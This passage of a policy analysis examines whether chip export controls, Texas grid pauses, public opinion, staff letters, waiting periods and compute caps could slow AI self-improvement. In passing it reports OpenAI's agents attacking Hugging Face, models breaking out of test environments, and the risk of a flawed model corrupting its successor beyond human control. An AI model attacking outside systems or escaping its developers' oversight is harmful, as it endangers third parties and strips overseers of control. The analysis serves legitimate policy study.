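The United States has refused compute to developers on a larger scale than anyone else. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 but never cut China off completely. In January 2026 the government agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May officials had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The manufacturers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

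An H200 has the same peak processing power as an H100, so the approved chips, spread over many companies, would have roughly equalled half of OpenAI's fleet. Few seem to have arrived. Nvidia called its shipments "limited", and in November it said it had stopped them even though it had approval.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad to run models on hardware they could not import. Data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly served Chinese customers after 2022. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

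Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes export restrictions that the US Commerce Department introduced on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, whoever the customer is. Data centres that already served restricted companies had 90 days to get a licence.

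A "large amount" starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To see what that allows, take the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for similar chips, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and assume that training achieves a quarter of it. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 750 chips would perform

750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

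That is about a seventieth of the training compute at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, or for experiments on small models, without triggering the rule. A frontier training run would need far more, and the rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres to make it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a run.

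The United States does not allow Nvidia's Blackwell chips to be exported to China, but Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on these chips. If he is right, export controls may have made the best hardware scarcer and more expensive for these companies, but did not stop them from using it.

Companies behind the frontier may also need less compute, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on R&D compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Denain and Wu think that copying could explain why MiniMax put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. But Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too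 few to establish one. Copying would help a developer catch up, but one that wanted to run the loop past the frontier would have to spend compute on its own failed experiments.

### The Texas pause

State governments can limit data centres' access to electricity, which is harder to smuggle than chips. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit the projects waiting to join the grid before connecting any more data centres. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that the state's record demand, set less than two weeks earlier, was 91 gigawatts.

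Data centre developers alone were seeking nearly five times as much power as all of Texas had ever used at once, and more than 200 times what OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. Nobody could build all of the proposed projects, and regulators had to find out which ones were serious whether or not the governor intervened.

ERCOT had been about to start Batch Zero, its first group study of how much power each large project could have. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to take part, which comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. Ten days after that deadline, Abbott issued his order and ERCOT postponed the study.

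*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that by mid-August the audit covered up to 300 projects, several of which ERCOT had already planned to audit. Abbott's order set no end date, and *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) advised lenders to allow for open-ended delays. The article also said a developer might avoid the order by building in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or by generating all its power on site and staying off the grid.

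The pause did not affect data centres that were already connected. Abbott asked who owned and financed each new project, how much power and water it would use, and what it would do about noise and traffic, but not what it would compute. A site for training frontier models faced the same questions as one for mining cryptocurrency. Texas could therefore delay a self-improvement loop, or approve all the power it needed, without anyone in the state government knowing that it existed.

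### Local opposition and "social permission"

Elsewhere in the country, opponents have stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that local pushback led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion, or about $28 billion a year, a small part of the hundreds of billions that companies spend annually. Some of the cancelled capacity has probably gone to towns that were willing to take it, which would be harder if most towns refused.

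Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the pieces of text that models produce, unless AI improves people's lives in areas such as health. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) reports his remarks. Nadella was urging the industry to find better uses for AI and did not propose that it use less electricity.

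By his standard, self-improvement is one of the hardest uses to defend. When Claude rewrites Anthropic's training code, patients don't benefit unless a later model helps them. But residents can't easily object to this use alone, because the same data centre may also run a chatbot they like.

### Whether a shortage would stop the loop

Developers who are refused new data centres can still use their existing ones, and many self-improvement loops would easily run on those. Anthropic spent $18,000 on compute for the Claude agents that worked on weak supervisors. A thousand experiments of that size would cost $18 million, less than 0.1% of the $25 billion that OpenAI might spend on R&D compute in 2026.

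A loop can also free up compute. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic on the chips, and cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for research. If demand stays the same, a fifth of the serving chips can move to research, raising its share of the fleet from 50% to 60% and giving it 20% more compute with no new chips.

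However, OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity, so customers may have used up the whole saving. Savings of this kind also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

Some theoretical models give software a much larger role. Like the growth model behind Davidson's example, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) holds compute roughly constant and gives experiments no separate role. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly sets aside the possibility that experiments or training runs need more compute than is available. Neither model can show that a loop would continue through a chip shortage, because both leave out that constraint.

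One argument that compute limits self-improvement is that some experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppose a company has enough compute for eight near-frontier experiments this year, and each will take four times as much next year. If it adds no chips, it will be able to run only two. Better algorithms don't bring the number back up if the company also uses them to make its next model more ambitious, because experiments then have to be larger to stay near the frontier.

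*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, extra researchers soon have too few experiments to work with.

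The estimate depended on whether it counted raw computing power or near-frontier experiments. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well into the range where a self-improvement loop could continue without new chips. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay because the models kept growing, yet the companies did not switch from experiments to staff. Counting experiments gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

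Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is correct. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final training runs. The mismatch does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the ratio changed much over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

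Evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research showing that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough compute to exploit it, and a loop that produced only better algorithms would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected ever more compute and had no reason to look for other kinds. A long compute shortage could lead them and their AI agents to look for algorithms that also help smaller models.

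For now, a developer that could not get more chips would probably slow down. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Even if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive with Claude, the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point. The inputs are rough, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so this conclusion could change soon.

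A delay in getting more chips sets a fast-growing company back a long way. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a six-month delay to all its new capacity would leave it with half the computing power it had planned for any given date. The Texas pause was much milder, since it affected one state and OpenAI could look for power in others. It would have been harder on a newcomer. The five developers in the table already had the equivalent of about six million H100s between them, while a company with no chips of its own would have to rent from a company that already leases to those developers or wait for a grid connection.

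## Public, professional and political acceptance

Pollsters have often asked Americans about the pace of AI and about superintelligence, and most people want more restraint. They have hardly asked about AI that improves itself, so the public's view of it has to be inferred. Texas officials left a similar gap when they audited planned data centres in 2026 and did not ask what the chips would compute. The people who build AI systems have been more explicit about their views, and many of them want a way to slow down.

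### The pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% of Americans thought the pace was too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). That poll ran from 24 to 28 September, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast" (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

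OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the February and September polls, yet the share of people worried about AI's speed barely changed, from 63% to 64%. It may even have fallen, because Pew's February poll let people answer "not sure". Among those who named a pace, 75% chose "too quickly" in February (63 ÷ 84) and 65% did in September (64 ÷ 99). Differences between the two pollsters' methods may account for that drop, but there is no sign in these results that the summer's incidents changed many minds.

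### Stopping, slowing and banning

Other polls asked about stopping AI or about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave respondents short descriptions of the key terms before they answered its survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used online panels that people choose to join, and made respondents choose between pairs of policies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on pace, and El Balad's Arabic news report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the complete results. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm.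 Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, discusses one by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
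| AI Policy Institute, same survey | 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's, or require safety and security standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Bryson Gillette, late Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 Sept 2026 | US adults | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% go faster |
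| Blue Rose Research, reported 28 Nov 2026 | Just over 2,000 US adults | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58% yes |

In the two AI Policy Institute results, support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. It fell by two thirds when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead of no regulation. The institute also found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

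Polls disagree about a pause, probably because they offer different answer options. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll question about a single bill, with no milder alternative. The 68% is therefore more comparable to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation than to the 21% who preferred one to standards. The poll also came out on 10 September, 13 days before the sponsors introduced the bill, so few respondents can have known its details.

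Limits on AI are easier to agree with when they are conditional. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, compared with the 58% who opposed superintelligent AI in Bryson Gillette's survey. Even someone eager to have superintelligence could accept that condition. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

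The wording of a poll question may reverse the difference between age groups. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 41% of those under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. When AP-NORC asked adults about the speed of AI, 70% of those under 30 chose "too fast", compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. The two results are compatible, because a young person can be excited about AI and still want it to arrive more slowly.

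None of the questions in the table mentions a company using AI to build AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the broad sense includes both Claude making Anthropic's training code run faster and a machine designing its own successor without human control. Respondents would probably react mildly to the first and much more strongly to the second. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), whereas much of the concern about RSI is about harm by autonomous agents.

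### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, people who work on frontier models published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

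The letter asks for the means to slow down later, which people can support without agreeing on when, or whether, to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not ask anyone to pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks survival depends on it.

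Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among them. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared an early count of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

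| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

These shares don't measure staff opinion. The LinkedIn totals include people in sales and administration, and someone who did not sign may never have seen the letter. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people.

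OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore fairly safe for staff at those two companies. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take rapid self-improvement seriously, but weak evidence that they would defy an employer who pursued it.

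Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the letter still understated the danger. He objected that the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" could mean either dealing with models that break out of test environments or preventing AI from wiping out humanity. He also doubted that security measures would help once self-improvement was well under way. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but considered that a strength, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

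### Objections from researchers

Academic researchers have worked openly on self-improvement, and some of their colleagues think they should not work on it at all. The first formal workshop on RSI was held at a major machine-learning conference in April 2026, and its organisers expected more than 500 people. Before the workshop, the online magazine Foom interviewed David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who called the research "unconscionable" and complained that the field treated it like an arcane mathematical problem with no consequences for society.

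Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, conceded that the organisers could have emphasised safety more clearly, but said that RSI was at an early stage and that they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods, including safety research. His reply is reasonable for an agent that edits its own prompts, which can do little damage. It is less convincing for the field as a whole, because companies can use methods from academic papers in their training processes, and the academics have no say in how the methods are used. Foom adds that most classic arguments about RSI's dangers predate current ways of building AI, so it is hard to tell which arguments apply to which methods.

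Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement in which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that AI should copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. To show how hard meaningful approval has become, they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

Krueger also co-wrote, with Field and Douglas, the survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers (56%) ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. People can also rank something as a serious risk without refusing to work on it, as the signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic show.

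Other researchers have no objection because they don't expect much to happen. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says AI writing more of Anthropic's code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". He sees no cause for concern and does not believe that Anthropic really wants to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". This acceptance depends on a technical judgement, so it could disappear quickly if full RSI began to look likely.

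The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much more than the employees' letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Judging by 2026 polls, developers would not meet the condition of public buy-in. But the prohibition would cover only superintelligence, not the automation of AI research, so a developer could continue automating its research as long as it claimed to be building something less than superintelligence.

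### How disapproval becomes a constraint

Disapproval can stop a training run only if voters elect people who will pass a law, or if staff, investors, customers or insurers withhold something the developer needs.

Electoral politics had produced bills by late 2026, including the one from Sanders and Casar, but no federal limit on self-improvement. Neither party had clearly gained from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. President Trump continued to oppose slowing AI down, although 67% disapproved of how he handled it.

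A politician can also lose votes by backing a popular limit if its opponents care more about it than its supporters do. Suppose 60% of voters favour a limit on self-improvement and 20% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the limit gains 1.2% of the electorate and loses 2%. If 4% of the supporters would do so, the candidate gains 2.4%, which is more than the 2% lost. Polls that cover only AI can't measure how much people care about it compared with other issues, such as prices. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't tell us how they would vote.

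Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Since late 2024, confidence that AI would act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If this confidence depends on which party holds the White House, bipartisan support for regulation may not survive a partisan fight over a particular bill.

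Staff can apply pressure sooner than voters. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed the warning but stayed at the company. Days later Amodei called for a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Coxon's warning may not have caused the change, since the Hugging Face attack and a report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research had also alarmed people. Staff may have had a more direct effect at OpenAI, where researchers raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company dropped its release.

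Automation makes staff refusals less effective, because a developer whose agents do most of the engineering can lose many engineers and continue. The people who choose research directions would be harder to replace while models remain poor at that work, so a few senior researchers could still slow recursive self-improvement by refusing to take part. However, they may rarely encounter public anger. Teslo quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly everyone unemployable. Lin agreed that people should be angry with him, but added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

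Investors reacted badly to the September calls for restraint. AI stocks fell that week, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering, which postponed a large new source of money. Falling share prices and delayed funding give companies a financial reason not to slow down. The government has a reason too, because AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of the US economy in 2027, and a slump in the industry would hurt many people outside it.

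Customers have not withdrawn their business on any comparable scale. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from June, while 63% were extremely or very worried about it. When customers do cancel a subscription, the developer can't easily tell whether they object to self-improvement or to the price.

In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such exclusions could discourage a hospital or a bank from using an AI product, because it would have to pay for any mistakes itself. They would put much less pressure on a developer that uses a model only for its own research, because that work has no outside customers who might sue.

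### Accepting the product but not the loop

People can use AI more without becoming more accepting of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed, uses AI to prepare assignments and is frustrated that the president opposes regulating it. Her position is consistent, because she can judge the quality of a worksheet herself but not that of a model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses to train its successor.

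Using AI often may make people more willing to leave decisions to AI companies. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), frequent users supported regulation but were more open to involving technology companies in it, while people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge wanted tighter control. If use spreads faster than knowledge, public opposition to the companies could weaken without people having considered self-improvement.

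Some people would object to full RSI even if developers proved it safe, because they oppose where it leads. When Blue Rose asked about futures that AI companies describe as successes, 65% of respondents opposed a world without work, only 20% welcomed a life without work, and 68% wanted people to make all major decisions. Opponents of driverless taxis in Washington similarly cared more about jobs than crash statistics.

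For now, people who dislike the future that AI companies are building help to pay for it, because they cannot subscribe to a chatbot without also funding a company that is automating AI research. Many also doubt that their views matter. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that AI will take his job, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 5% of respondents wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible, but about half expected companies to develop it quickly and with minimal safeguards.

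## Waiting periods, compute caps and capability thresholds: how they work and how much time they buy

Most Americans polled in 2026 wanted AI to develop more slowly. To slow it, a law has to limit something that officials can measure. By the end of the year, most proposals limited how soon a developer may use a new model for research, how much computing power the research may use, or how capable a model may become before its developer has to show that it is safe.

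### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a developer may not use a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days initially and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. That 14-day period begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

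Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model on 1 March. Until 15 March, its staff can test the model and use it for alignment, security and safety work, but the agents that improve training code for the next model have to keep running on an older one. Under the legal version, the wait would end between 30 April and 30 May. The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during the wait.

A waiting period is simple because nobody has to decide how dangerous a model is, but someone still has to decide which models trigger it. Amodei's proposed law would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. A developer could also delay declaring training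 finished and meanwhile use an intermediate copy of the model for research.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, describes a version that avoids the first problem. Developers could use a model for AI R&D only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier, even if it was only a small improvement on earlier models. The public would usually get each model before the developer's own research agents did, which is the reverse of what happened with Anthropic's Mythos.

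Someone also has to decide what counts as capability research. Anthropic exempts safety work, but much research improves both safety and capability. Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that it has not promised to publish a log of the jobs that use a new model. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The AI Futures Project would have auditors examine how companies use their models, and would drop the exemption for safety work if companies exploited it.

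The length of the wait matters more when new models arrive quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites one tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that rate, a 14-day wait would leave the company five weeks to use its newest model for research before the next one came out. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would usually come out before the company could use the previous one.

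### How far a wait delays automation

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones. One is full automation of AI R&D, when AI does research as well as the best human researchers. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
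|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he assumes that it takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal, though, covers only significantly better models. In late 2026 it had no bill text or sponsor, according to Tech Trenches, so a start in January was very unlikely. The 14-day figures depend on a developer keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

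Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Final training runs use a small share of a developer's research compute, and discoveries made in those six weeks can go into the postponed run. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each successive model.

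A toy example shows how repeated waits add up. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each generation of models takes six months of unaided work to build, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the developer may use it. Without a wait, the fifth generation arrives after

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months.

Now add a wait of w months, during which researchers continue with the older model. After the first generation arrives, they work at the old speed for w months and complete w months' worth of the six. The remaining 6 − w months of work goes twice as fast, so the second generation takes

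w + (6 − w)/2 = 3 + w/2 months.

The wait delays the next generation by only half its length, because the older model does half as much work in that time as the new one would have. Fourteen days is 0.46 months, so each of the four later generations takes 0.23 months longer, and the fifth arrives after about 12.5 months.

With a wait of 75 days (2.47 months), the second and third generations each take 1.23 months longer and arrive after 10.2 and 13.0 months. By then the developer can use the second-generation model, which makes research four times as fast as unaided work, so the fourth generation takes 1.5 months and arrives after 14.5 months. The wait on the third-generation model ends at 15.4 months. Until then, researchers work on the fifth generation at four times the unaided speed and complete 3.9 months' worth of unaided work. With the third-generation model they work at eight times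 the unaided speed and finish the remaining 2.1 months' worth in about eight days, so the fifth generation arrives after 15.7 months.

| Wait | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 9.0 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| 14 days | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 75 days | 6.0 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| 9 months | 6.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 21.8 |

The 14-day wait delays the fifth generation by four weeks, and the 75-day wait delays it by about four months. Both delays are close to Lifland's estimates for white-collar work, but this is a coincidence, because the toy model's numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic.

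In the toy model, a wait also matters more the longer the loop runs. Without a wait, the total time never exceeds 12 months, however many generations follow. With a 75-day wait, the tenth generation arrives after about 18 months, and the total time grows without limit as more generations follow. Progress still becomes extremely fast, but a model can't contribute to its successors until 75 days after its own training.

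The delay depends heavily on how much each model speeds up research. If each model multiplies the speed by g, a wait of length w delays each generation by w(1 − 1/g), as long as the next generation takes longer than the wait. That is half the wait when g = 2, but only a sixth when g = 1.2. At g = 1.2, a 75-day wait would delay the fifth generation by 50 days, compared with the roughly 21.5 months it would take to reach without a wait. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because a waiting period causes the most delay when self-improvement is fast, and people who doubt that it will be fast should expect little disruption.

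The doubling in the toy model is probably far too strong for 2026. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that Anthropic's own use of AI had probably caused about 80% of the speed-up.

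METR's estimate can be used to work out roughly how much a wait would have slowed Anthropic's research. Suppose AI caused the whole speed-up and research had sped up steadily over a year. A developer limited to models 75 days older would then work as fast as it did 75 days earlier. If its speed doubled over the year, it would work at 2^(−75/365) ≈ 0.87 of its current speed, or 13% slower. Across METR's range, the slowdown would be 5% to 20%. With the same doubling, a 14-day wait would slow research by about 3%.

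Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether delays of this size are enough. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If the main danger is a flawed model corrupting its successor before anyone has examined it, 60 days of testing could help a great deal. It would help much less if nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, because two more months are unlikely to be enough to find out how.

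### Caps on AI R&D compute

A compute cap limits how much compute a developer can use for experiments, training runs and research agents that make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project would set this limit by requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of their compute for other uses. For example, a developer might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

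OpenAI spent about half of its compute on R&D in 2025, so a company like it would have to cut that share to a tenth of its size. Suppose again that research effort equals √(labour × compute for experiments). If people do all the research, labour stays the same and effort falls to √0.1, or about 32%. If AI does all the research, labour also falls to a tenth, because the AI runs on the capped chips too, and effort falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%. A cap therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work.

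The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to make models more capable, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. Including that gain, effort falls to 45% of its previous level if people do the research, or to 20% if AI does.

A cap can also limit how fast research compute grows. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months, AI would take about 15 months to progress from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a month of working hours, and about 30 months at half the growth rate. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experimental compute, so it excludes the possibility that a self-improvement loop could accelerate on existing chips. If that assumption is wrong,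 a cap on growth would delay progress less.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, proposes three measures. A hard cap on total R&D compute would address dangers that can appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model. Below the cap, a tax that rises with compute use would address gradual harms, which society needs time to adapt to. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would make evasion harder.

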